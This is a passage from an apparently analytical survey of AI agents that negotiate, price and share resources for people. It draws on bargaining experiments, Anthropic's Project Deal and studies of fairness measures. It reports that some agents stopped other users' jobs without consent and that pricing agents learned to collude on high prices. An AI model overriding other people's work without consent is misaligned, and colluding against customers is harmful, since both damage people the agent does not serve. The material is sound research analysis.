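One reason is that GPT-5.4 did not bargain like the theory's player 1. It opened with an offer of 40 points in 253 of 260 cases. As player 2, it refused 41 of the students' opening offers, and in 40 of those cases its counteroffer would have earned it, and any firm using it, less than the offer it refused. It typically offered player 1 about 58 points in the second stage, which left it 42 points worth about 17.

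People gave the AI's earnings the most weight when deciding whether to accept an unequal offer. If the points could go to another student, they almost never refused. When acceptance rises from 86.0 to 97.6 percent, an agent that opens by offering 40 points and keeping 60 averages about 59 points from immediate agreements instead of 52. A firm could therefore profit from reminding customers that there are people behind its agent. But customers may feel less sympathy for a company's shareholders than these participants felt for a fellow student, especially since every participant had the same chance of being the beneficiary.

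An earlier experiment also found that people care who benefits. In *Ultimatum bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024) had people play the ultimatum game, which allows only one offer, against either a person or an algorithm. The algorithm imitated human behavior, maximized its gains, or came with no explanation. People generally treated all of these opponents alike, but they were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings benefited a person.

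Other experiments have found that people do treat AI bargainers differently. Fu and colleagues cite a repeated ultimatum game in which people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from a person. In *For What It's Worth*, Erlei and colleagues (2022) had 480 participants play an extended ultimatum game in which responders could choose their opponent. Many responders preferred a person to an autonomous AI, even when this cost them money. In the last five rounds of the Osaka experiment, by contrast, people accepted unequal offers from the AI more often than from each other. Those who faced the AI also reported less anger and disappointment. Firms will gain if people get used to unequal offers from software, but ten rounds in a laboratory are not much evidence of a lasting change.

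People can also do worse when they bargain with AI agents. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which people played retailers and language models played their suppliers. Most outcomes resembled those between two people. But when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the AI suppliers got higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the surplus.

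### How much language models offer

Not all language models make a steady offer of 40 points, as GPT-5.4 does. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models how they would divide sums from $10 to $10,000 in the ultimatum game, and what smallest share they would accept. The models sometimes played for themselves and sometimes advised a person.

| Model | Average share offered | Average minimum accepted |
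|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion-parameter version | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 67.9% | 36.3% |

People in such experiments offer slightly more than 40 percent on average. The larger Llama model's average is close to this only because it combines two extremes. With 10 dollars at stake and another AI as the responder, the model offered roughly 92 percent when playing for itself and about 20 percent when advising a person.

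An AI agent could lose its user money by offering either too much or too little. When Mistral advised someone who was bargaining with an AI over 10 dollars, it once suggested keeping 1 dollar and giving away 9, to make acceptance as likely as possible. In the revised version of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that such offers look altruistic but reflect the risk of refusal. GPT-5 mini offered too little. It advised one person dividing 10 dollars with another to offer about 3.5 percent. If people refuse anything below 25 percent, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, this advice loses the user about 92 percent of what they could have earned from another person.

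These extremes may be specific to the models they tested, several of which are small enough to run on a laptop. In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu repeated the experiment with five consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each offered between 30 and 47 percent on average, within the usual human range. An agent like this would probably reach a deal with most people, and its principal would keep somewhat more than half.

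### Equal totals from different conduct

Two groups can create the same surplus while their members treat each other very differently. Qian and colleagues used a chip-trading game that shows this clearly. Three players each start with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colors. A player can propose trading some chips of one color for some of another, and either other player can accept. After nine proposals, the players keep any increase in the value of their chips.

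Suppose a blue chip is worth 90 cents to Ann and 20 cents to Ben, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If Ann gives Ben three green chips for three blue ones, she gains $1.20 and he gains $0.90. If she gives five green chips for the same three blue ones, she gains $0.20 and he gains $1.90. The surplus is $2.10 either way, because green chips work like money.

Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people to play in groups of three. They gave the same starting chips and values to groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents, programs that update their estimates of the other players' values after every acceptance or refusal. People and GPT-4o agents did about equally well. With three chip colors, people achieved 59 percent of the best attainable surplus and GPT-4o agents achieved up to 62 percent. Groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents never averaged more than 45 percent.

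People tended to offer as many chips as they asked for, and many said afterward that they had tried to be fair or collaborative. The language models made more generous proposals, sometimes offering five chips for one, and other language models usually accepted. Some of these trades lost money for the model that proposed them. The models also accepted deals early, which used up chips they could have traded on better terms later. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave. Other players often refused, but the Bayesian agents' groups still reached the highest surplus.

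People, language models and Bayesian agents each traded only within their own group. A generous agent loses little among other generous agents, because it receives offers like its own. Among Bayesian agents, it would probably keep giving chips away and leave its principal poorer. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and newer models may bargain quite differently. The result still shows why a firm shouldn't choose a negotiator by how much surplus its copies create when they trade with each other.

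The same problem appears when one model represents both a buyer and a seller. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied the sale of a house for which the seller would accept 225,000 dollars and the buyer would pay up to 235,000. Pairs of people typically agreed on 230,000, the midpoint. When either of two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, played both sides, it typically settled on 225,000, which gave the whole surplus to the buyer's principal.

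### A market where every trader had an agent

In the most realistic test so far, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell real belongings for them. Claude, Anthropic's model, first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. Each agent then had 100 dollars to spend and negotiated in a Slack channel without consulting the person it represented.

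Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't know which version would count until they had completed a survey about all four. They then exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus versions, in which agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

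Anthropic compared sales of the same items across the markets and estimated that an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, a broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals on average.

Together, the two estimates imply that an item would sell for about $5.13 more with Opus selling to Haiku than with Haiku selling to Opus. If both sides upgrade from Haiku to Opus, though, the effects nearly cancel, and the price rises by only 23 cents. Each person has a reason to get the better agent, but most of the price advantage disappears once everyone has it. In a commercial market, they would all still be paying the company that sells the better model.

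People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku agents 4.06. Some deals could still have seemed unfair, because ratings of deals that seemed unfair to the buyer would offset ratings of those that seemed unfair to the seller. But people's satisfaction with their deals didn't differ significantly either.

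Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance, but the result doesn't rule out that the better agent affected how people felt.

Asking for a tougher negotiator didn't noticeably help. Sellers who asked for aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's instructions to their agents do affect the results.

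The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and they traded with colleagues. Some wanted their agents to be nice. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. The price estimates are based on completed deals, which the agents chose, so they may overstate Opus's advantage if it was better at finding good opportunities. A market of strangers and professional sellers could produce larger gaps, and people with more at stake might also watch for them more closely.

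### Contracts between firms' agents

Liang and Xu found that the principal with the stronger model always got the better terms, as Project Deal might suggest, when both models came from the same company, but not when they came from different companies. They ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. One agent represented a seller who makes a product for $30 a unit, and the other a buyer who resells it for $60. The agents had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer's agent knew whether demand would be high or low.

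When each model bargained with itself, the agents reached agreement in 98.9 percent of negotiations and captured 95.4 percent of the best attainable surplus, before any deduction for delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. The instructions reduced the value of a deal with every round, so delay removed another 21 to 34 percent of the best attainable surplus, depending on how patient the two sides were. Liang and Xu treat this loss as a stress test. A round between language models takes seconds, so a firm would lose that much only if each round also involved something slow, such as a manager's approval.

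Some agents agreed to contracts that lost money for their own principals, although their instructions told them not to. This happened in 19.2 percent of negotiations for the weakest group of models, 0.6 percent for the middle group and none for the strongest. Buyers' agents made most of these mistakes. Suppose a buyer orders 80 units to resell at 60 dollars each, and average demand is 80. A careless agent would expect revenue of 4,800 dollars and might agree to pay 4,700. But demand will sometimes fall below 80, and the buyer can't sell more than 80 when it's higher. If demand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, expected sales are about 76 units, worth 4,561 dollars, so the buyer loses 139 dollars on average, which the seller gains. A simple profit check by other software would catch this kind of mistake.

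The next table shows how the strongest models from different companies divided the surplus.

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Buyer's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | GPT-5.2 | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Max | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | Gemini 3 Pro | 79.0% |

Every pair of companies' models captured more than 95 percent of the best attainable surplus. But a firm that sold through Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to a buyer using Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept only 21 percent of the surplus. When Qwen3-Max negotiated for both sides, the buyer's share reached 91 percent. The model seems to concede a lot when selling, which is easy to miss if it also finds efficient contracts. Companies update their models often, so these results could already be out of date.

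Capability did help between models from the same company. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35.2 percent of the surplus. GPT-5.2 got 52.3 percent as the buyer when they swapped roles.

Patience influenced the split more than anything else did, but less than theory predicts. When the buyer was impatient and the seller patient, the buyers' agents got 40 percent, compared with about 13 percent in equilibrium. When the buyer was patient and the seller impatient, they got 71 percent instead of 91. These agents therefore reduced the stronger side's advantage. This helps a weak bargainer, but a firm in a strong position would have a reason to look for an agent that fully exploits that position.

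### When sellers' software keeps prices high

Customers don't take part when competing sellers' pricing programs adjust to each other. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them 4 dollars a unit. Every day, 100 customers each buy one from the cheaper shop, or split evenly between the shops if the prices are equal. Each shop can charge 8 or 10 dollars.

| Prices | First shop's daily profit | Second shop's daily profit | Customers pay in total |
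|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 8 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| First charges 8, second charges 10 | 400 | 0 | 800 |
| Both charge 10 | 300 | 300 | 1,000 |

On any single day, a shop does better by charging 8, whatever the other charges. This is why competition normally protects customers. But suppose each shop responds to a price cut by charging 8 for the next two days. A shop that undercuts then earns 400 + 200 + 200 = 800 dollars over three days, less than the 900 it would have earned by staying at 10. So neither shop has a reason to cut its price, and the customers pay 200 dollars more a day than if both charged 8.

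Software can learn to do this without instructions to collude. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed it in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, using simulated firms whose programs set prices by *Q-learning*. Such a program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each price, given the prices that all firms charged last time. After each round, it updates the entry for the price it just used:

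new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + *d* × best estimate for the next round),

where α sets how fast the program learns and *d* is its patience. At first the program tries many prices at random. The term with *d* lets it learn that a price cut today leads to a less profitable situation tomorrow, if the other program tends to respond with a cut of its own.

The programs consistently learned to charge more than competitive prices, although they couldn't communicate. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. This is worrying because it shows that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, rather than just failing to find profitable ones. They needed a huge number of simulated rounds to learn this, which would be impractical for a shop that changes its prices once a day.

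Pricing agents built on language models don't have to start from random prices. Araujo and Uhlig cite work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), who found that these agents could collude, quickly reaching prices above the competitive level without being told to. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. A manager who asks for high long-run profits could therefore cause collusion without intending to.

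In the example with two shops, the sellers together earn 600 dollars a day instead of 400, and the customers lose the 200 dollars that the sellers gain. The total surplus also falls if some customers stop buying. Suppose 10 of the 100 would pay 8 dollars but not 10. The shops still earn 540 dollars, but ten people go without a product they value at more than it costs to make. Each seller's agent has served its principal well, but the customers do worse because the agents have stopped competing for them, as in the three-party Shapley example.

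### One agent each or one for everyone

When colleagues share a budget, their agents may instead coordinate too little. *Worse Together* measured the resulting loss in four environments by comparing separate agents with a single shared one. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget for AI computing that is too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers each want their code in a software release, but the testing system can't process all of it before the deadline. The third is a fully booked clinic where an urgent patient can get an appointment only if someone with a routine one moves. The fourth involves group food orders and shared travel bookings.

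The scores below are for teams whose agents could exchange messages. For the first two environments, the score is the value of the completed work as a share of the best attainable. For the clinic, it is how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Environment | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
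|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Under the computing budget, many agents in large teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66 percent in teams of 4 to 10 percent in teams of 16. The principals of inactive agents gained nothing from having a representative. Adding an agent whose only job was to direct the others improved results at every team size. Teams of four and eight with a leader told to rank jobs by value did better than the single agent that served everyone.

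Some agents took resources from other people. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. A language model judged whether users had consented, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against people's. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. If an agent stops a colleague's minor job to finish an important one, the group's total rises, but the colleague's job is left unfinished.

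A single agent also has to turn some people down. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens, the units of text that language models process, but the budget was 100 million. An agent that maximizes total value will give the tokens to the researchers with the most valuable jobs. Whoever decides what counts as valuable therefore also decides who goes without, even though the agent may nominally serve everyone. With separate agents, each researcher at least has an agent to argue for their work.

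That advantage disappears if nobody reads the arguments. In the orders and bookings, one person in each group made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent honored the request about twice as often as a team did. The agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the request, but the message was in its working context only 47 to 67 percent of the time at that point.

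When the researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5, 45.5 percent succeeded without any changes. Allowing only a leader to place the order raised the success rate to 47.4 percent, while having the system block the order until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1 percent. The block protected the person who made the request without requiring the agents to become more considerate.

Better instructions also removed the disadvantage of separate agents in the clinic. The researchers told each agent to insist on a same-day appointment for an urgent patient, to act on information from relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success with Opus 5 rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for a single agent without these instructions. This improvement left patients with routine appointments worse off, because some were moved to make room for urgent patients.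 The score includes whether a displaced patient gets another appointment, but not the extra wait or the day off work that the patient may have to rearrange.

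## How to measure whether a split is fair

A patient whose routine appointment moves to make room for an urgent one is worse off than she was yesterday. She may be no worse off than with a human receptionist, who might have moved her too. Whether the booking agent has cost her anything depends on the baseline, and there are at least four to choose from:

- *Before*: what she had before the agents arrived.
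- *Agent absent*: what she would have today if the agent weren't there.
- *Agent fully helpful*: what she would have if the agent did everything it could for her.
- *Human partner*: what she would have with a typical person in the agent's place.

### One outcome, several verdicts

In the bar experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, people have a cost of 0.096 at the machine's optimum. This is a gain compared with the Nash equilibrium (0.144) but a loss compared with the outcome where they lead (0.080). A fully helpful machine would have brought their cost to zero.

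The game doesn't determine which comparison is right. Braun and colleagues found that pairs of people in similar movement games mostly ended up at Nash equilibria, so a human partner might also have left the person at 0.144. Against that baseline, a machine that steers people purely for its own benefit is a better partner than a human. The "agent absent" baseline has no clear meaning here, because the person's cost always depends on some action by the machine.

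All four comparisons are possible for traffic. In the two-road example, an operator sent a fleet of 100 cars down the faster road, and the other 900 drivers then averaged 15.41 minutes.

| Baseline | Other drivers' average in the baseline | Loss caused by the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fleet | 15.00 minutes | 25 seconds |
| Fleet's cars absent | 13.76 minutes | 1 minute 39 seconds |
| Fleet fully helpful | 14.36 minutes | 1 minute 3 seconds |
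| People driving the same 100 cars | 15.00 minutes | 25 seconds |

The "absent" baseline is the harshest on the fleet, because even a fully helpful car takes up space on the road. At a junction, however, comparing the fleet with a helpful car can be harsher. Sun and colleagues point out that a helpful car could block other traffic to let a driver through.

The human-partner baseline seems the best of the four for judging whether automation has hurt other drivers. If we compare against a road without the cars, we blame the fleet for congestion that the previous drivers also caused. The "before" baseline gives the same answer as the human-partner baseline at first, but it goes out of date as the city grows or the roads change. The "fully helpful" baseline shows how much more an agent could do, but if we used it to test for harm, almost everyone would count as harmed.

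The agent's principal also shouldn't be able to make the baseline worse. In the simulations by Jamróz and colleagues, a malicious fleet could attract customers by slowing down everyone who drove themselves. A customer who joins is better off than if they kept driving, but their trip may still be slower than before the fleet existed.

### Seven measures and how they fail

Let *u*ᵢ be what party *i* ends up with and *b*ᵢ its baseline. The party's *gain* is

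*g*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ,

with the order reversed for travel times and other costs. This is the most informative single measure because it identifies who lost, but any dispute about the baseline carries over to it.

A change passes the *Pareto test* if no *g*ᵢ is negative and at least one is positive. The test needs no common unit, so it works even when a driver's gain is measured in minutes and a firm's in dollars. But a deal that gives a person one cent and a firm a million dollars passes. In a large group, almost every change fails, since one driver arriving a second later is enough to fail it.

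A party's *share of the surplus* is

*s*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ / (*g*₁ + *g*₂).

Dividing each side's gain by the total gain works when both sides gain. But in the first example, the person went from 5 points to 4 while the other seat went from 5 to 10. Their gains are −1 and 5, so their shares are −25 and 125 percent. The result is even more misleading when the total is negative. If a person gains 1 and a firm loses 3, the firm's share is 150 percent, as though it had taken everything.

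The *product of gains*, *g*₁ × *g*₂, which Nash's bargaining rule maximizes, has a similar defect. It is 6 whether the parties gain 2 and 3 or lose 2 and 3, so it only makes sense for outcomes in which neither party loses.

The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality among *n* people. It adds up the differences between all pairs and compares the sum with the average:

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*² × average *x*).

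If one person has 10 coins and three others have 2 each, the differences add up to 48 (counting each pair in both directions), and the Gini coefficient is *G* = 48 / (2 × 16 × 4) = 0.375. If everyone has the same amount, *G* is 0, even if that amount is tiny, so a designer can lower *G* by making the better-off poorer. *G* also doesn't account for who did the work, and it can take absurd values if some of the amounts are negative.

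Another measure of fairness is *u*ᵢ − φᵢ, the difference between what a party gets and its Shapley value, which measures what it contributes. Calculating the Shapley value requires knowing what every possible subgroup would achieve, and 20 people can form over a million subgroups. A deeper problem is that bargaining power affects the Shapley value itself. When two firms' agents bargained as one in the earlier example, the person's value fell from 8 to 6. She would have seemed fairly paid in both cases, because her Shapley value fell along with her pay.

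Marginal cost, which Psarou and colleagues put into their cars' reward, is useful for deciding whether a car should take a road. It isn't useful for dividing the blame for a traffic jam, because it is calculated for each car as if that car were the last to arrive. On road A of the two-road example, the marginal costs of all the cars add up to twice the total delay from congestion.

Finally, the *burden-adjusted gain* is

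*g*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ × *e*ᵢ,

where *e*ᵢ is the party's extra effort and *c*ᵢ is again the weight on each unit of it. No other measure here counts the cook's extra steps, but the result depends on who chooses *c*ᵢ.

### Minutes, money and hidden losers

The share of the surplus and the Gini coefficient require everyone's gains to be in a common unit, while the product of gains does not. Even when all the gains are in minutes, converting them to money can change how fair a split looks by either of the first two measures.

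Take 100 people in Ingolstadt whose trips used to last 20 minutes. With selfish routing, the 40 in automated cars save a total of 30 minutes, and the 60 human drivers lose a total of 20. Suppose time is valued at people's wages. If the riders earn 60 dollars an hour and the drivers 20, the riders gain 30 dollars and the drivers lose less than 7. If the wages are swapped, the riders gain 10 dollars and the drivers lose 20, so the same traffic counts as a net loss.

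Wages are a poor guide to what time is worth to people, since a dollar usually matters more to someone who has fewer of them. If a dollar matters three times as much to someone who earns a third as much, the lower wage and the greater value of each dollar cancel out, and everyone's minutes count equally. Counting minutes equally is therefore a reasonable default for travel. A default for effort is harder to find, because the same walk can be exercise for one cook and painful for another.

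Averages can also hide who loses. The fleet of 100 cars delayed the other drivers by 25 seconds on average, but the 585 on the faster road lost 56 seconds each, while the 315 on the slower road gained 33 seconds each because some traffic had left it. A fleet could bring the average loss to zero and still delay most of the other drivers. A report on a split should therefore give the percentage of people who lost and how much the worst-off lost, as well as the average for each group.

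### Three cases side by side

The next table applies the measures to the selfish cars in Ingolstadt, the steering machine and Anthropic's Project Deal. The Ingolstadt baseline is traffic before the automated cars, and the shares are calculated as if all trips were equally long. For Project Deal, the person is a seller whose agent is Claude Haiku, and the baseline is selling the same item to the same buyer with Claude Opus as the seller's agent.

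| Measure | Ingolstadt | Bar experiment, from Nash | Bar experiment, from person leading | Project Deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's gain | −1.66% | +0.048 | −0.016 | −$2.68 |
| Other side's gain | +3.74% | +0.020 | +0.020 | +$2.68 |
| Pareto test | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Person's share of surplus | −200% | 71% | −400% | Undefined |
| Gini coefficient of gains | Needs individual travel times | 0.21 | Meaningless | Undefined |
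| Product of gains | Negative | 0.00096 | Negative | Negative |
| Comparison with Shapley value | Needs results for subgroups | Needs scores for playing alone | Needs scores for playing alone | Needs each side's value for the item |
| Burden | No data | No separate data | No separate data | Interview under 10 minutes, the rest unmeasured |

The bar experiment has the fullest data, but the two baselines lead to opposite conclusions. Measured from the Nash equilibrium, the person gets 71 percent of the surplus, which makes the machine look generous even though it gave her interests no weight. Her share is −400 percent if the baseline is instead the outcome where she leads. That percentage is so extreme only because the total gain is just 0.004, and she loses less than the machine gains.

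In Project Deal, changing a price moves money between the buyer and the seller, so the total gain from the change is zero and each side's share of it is undefined. Compared with not trading, most deals probably helped both sides, but there were exceptions, such as when an agent bought a snowboard for someone who already owned the same one.

The Ingolstadt losses are also more certain than the overall benefit. Across three repetitions, human drivers lost 1.66 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points. The average improvement for all vehicles was 0.50 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points.

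### Can a deal that helps both sides exploit one of them?

Most philosophers use "exploit" to mean taking unfair advantage of someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who buys a bottle of water for 1,000 dollars. She would have died without it, so she gains from the deal, yet the seller seems to have exploited her. The usual explanation is that she is better off than the baseline of no deal but worse off than the baseline of a fair one.

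The fair deal is hard to define. An equal split of the surplus doesn't work as the standard, because if the hiker values her life at a million dollars, she gets 99.9 percent of the surplus and would count as exploiting the seller.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed judging a split against the price in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side can take advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. By this test, the hiker would pay about what water costs in a shop. The test also applies to the two shops whose pricing software kept the price at 10 dollars. A customer who values the product at 15 dollars gains 5, but would have gained 7 at the competitive price of 8.

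John Locke took a related view in the seventeenth century. He thought a merchant could justly charge more for corn in a town near famine, because that was the market price there. But he thought a merchant who usually sold anchors for 100 pounds could not justly charge 5,000 to the captain of a ship in distress. An AI agent that models people well could likewise set each customer's price by how desperate that customer is.

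Wertheimer's test has several critics. Kuyumcuoğlu explains in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that it considers only the transaction and ignores how well off the two sides otherwise are. Ruth Sample finds it too conservative and argues that a deal can exploit people by leaving their basic needs unmet. But two very poor people can trade fairly without meeting each other's needs, and a rich person can get an unfair price for a yacht.

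Hillel Steiner argues that an exchange is exploitative when an earlier injustice causes one side to gain more from it and the other less. John Roemer's test is whether a group would be better off, and the others worse off, if the group left with an equal share of society's assets. Matt Zwolinski objects that someone who demands a stranded hiker's entire wealth for a rescue exploits her even if she got lost through her own bad planning. He adds that a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house after arson profits from an injustice without exploiting anyone.

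Nicholas Vrousalis argues that exploitation is wrong because it is a form of domination, in which one side uses its power over the other to enrich itself. Richard Arneson replies that selling a sandwich to a hungry person at an ordinary price also profits from their need, and there's nothing wrong with that. Benjamin Ferguson says exploitation occurs only when one side gains unfairly and believes, or ought to believe, that the gain wrongs the other. On his account, a firm that never told its learning agent to charge desperate customers more can still be guilty if it should have noticed the agent doing so.

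Some philosophers doubt that such deals can be seriously wrong. Their main argument is the *non-worseness claim*, which holds that if a seller has every right not to sell, making a deal can't be worse than making none, provided both sides benefit and consent and nobody else is affected. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* argues that the literature has made this claim look more plausible than it is, and notes that Wertheimer himself rejects it. But *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that in many standard examples the consent is morally valid, so the deals aren't wrong.

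Whoever is right, the non-worseness claim covers only some of the cases here. The human drivers in Ingolstadt never agreed to anything, and they lost time. People in the bar experiment agreed to take part but couldn't see what the machine was doing. The claim fits voluntary bargains like those in Project Deal much better. Even there, it is an argument against banning unequal deals, which would leave the hiker without water, but not against changing their terms, since the hiker could still get water at a lower price.

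### Losses that people don't notice

Asking the people involved whether a split is fair doesn't require philosophers to agree on a test, but people can only judge the comparisons they can see. In Project Deal, sellers with Opus agents got an average of $24.18 from buyers with Haiku agents and $18.63 from buyers with Opus agents, though not always for the same items. Yet participants rated deals by Haiku and Opus agents as equally fair. A buyer with a Haiku agent saw one price and couldn't know what an Opus agent would have paid.

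Participants could compare outcomes when they ranked the results from all four markets, but even then they only weakly preferred Opus. They were ranking whole bundles of purchases and sales, so getting an item they liked could easily outweigh a few dollars.

People can also see unfairness that a formula misses. Chang and colleagues scored each division of work in their virtual bakery by

|*F*₁ + *F*₂| / 2,

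where zero is perfectly fair. *F*₁ is the difference between the two workers in how much skilled work they do, and *F*₂ is the difference in how much work they get that they like. If one worker does more of the skilled work and the other gets more of the enjoyable work, the two differences have opposite signs and can cancel out. The formula then gives a perfect score to a division that many people would call doubly unfair. This may be part of the reason that participants rated the algorithm so much lower than the simulation had predicted.

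The revised formula also has a gap because it divides how much a worker likes the assigned tasks by the worker's ability, not their effort. A skilled worker who does very little still counts as contributing a lot.

People's judgments are poor evidence of whether someone has lost money or time, which records can show more reliably. They are much better evidence of how tiring the extra work is, whether an alternative would have been acceptable, and which inequalities people mind. Asking people is most useful after they have seen what both sides got and what they would have got otherwise.

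### Turning a measure into a goal

A designer can also train an agent to maximize a fairness measure, but the agent will then exploit the measure's flaws. One common approach is an *inequity-averse* reward, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the parties:

*g*₁ + *g*₂ − *k* × |*g*₁ − *g*₂|.

In the example from bargaining theory, a person and a firm could gain (0, 10), (2, 7) or (4, 0), or any mixture of neighboring points. If the penalty weight *k* is below 0.2, the agent gives everything to the firm, for a joint score of 10. Between 0.2 and about 0.56, it picks (2, 7), and the joint score falls to 9. Above that, it picks equal gains of 3.11 each, and the joint score falls to 6.22. If *k* is above 1, the agent can raise its reward by destroying some of the firm's gain.

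Maximizing the product of gains also leads to (2, 7), which gives up one point. But this reward gives the firm an incentive to worsen the person's baseline. If the firm first makes her 4 points worse off without a deal, the product is highest at (1.33, 8). She loses two-thirds of a point and the firm gains one, although the agent is following the same "fair" rule.

Experiments have measured how some fairness goals affect the joint score. In the virtual bakery, the first fairness goal that Chang and colleagues tried cut output by 22 percent, from 24.55 cookies to 19.23, and the revised one cut it by 11 percent, though both tests were very small. In Ingolstadt, a weight of 0.2 on other people's delay made trips slightly slower on average than selfish routing did, but a weight of 0.1 improved both the split and the total. A fairer split can come with a better total when selfish behavior wastes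 something, as it does on a congested road. Where the selfish outcome already has the highest total, making the split fairer lowers the total unless the winners can pay the losers.

Ingolstadt could afford such *side payments*. If every rider in an automated car paid a toll worth 30 of the 45 seconds they save on a 20-minute trip, the city could fully compensate the human drivers, and each rider would still gain the equivalent of 15 seconds.

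Payments can't fully compensate the losers when the total has fallen. In the two-road example, the small fleet's passengers save about one hour in total and the other drivers lose more than six. It's also difficult to pay the right people. If each of the 900 other drivers received the value of 25 seconds, those on the faster road would still be 31 seconds short, while those on the slower road would be paid even though their trip had become quicker.

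### Improving every outcome without agreeing on a baseline

Suppose two firms' agents are in a standoff where each can dare or swerve, and both firms lose heavily if both dare. Each firm expects the other to swerve, so they disagree about the baseline, which is what would happen without a deal. A compromise that looks generous when measured against one firm's baseline looks like a loss when measured against the other's.

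A *safe Pareto improvement* avoids this dispute by making every possible outcome at least as good for both sides. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of chicken. In each cell, the first number is what the first player gets.

| Choices | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
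| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the new game is half the old payoff plus 2.5. Each player therefore has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, and should play the same way. Neither firm does worse in the new game, whatever the firms expected from the original one.

To create the new game, the players have their agents choose "dare" or "swerve" as tokens, and commit in advance to what they will really do for each pair of tokens. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 points and the second 0. The second player would never normally concede, because swerving is always better for it. But if the tokens are "dare" and "swerve", the second player concedes and the first transfers 3 points to it, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both tokens are "dare", a lottery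 between really daring and really swerving gives each player an average of −2.

A safe improvement can benefit one side more than the other. In another example by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, the first player is better off in three of the four outcomes and the second in none, and no improvement of this type could do more for either. A game may also have several safe improvements, so the players still have to bargain over which one to use, though failing to agree no longer leads to a crash. In tests on random games, payments between players made improvements much more common but also tended to make this bargaining harder.

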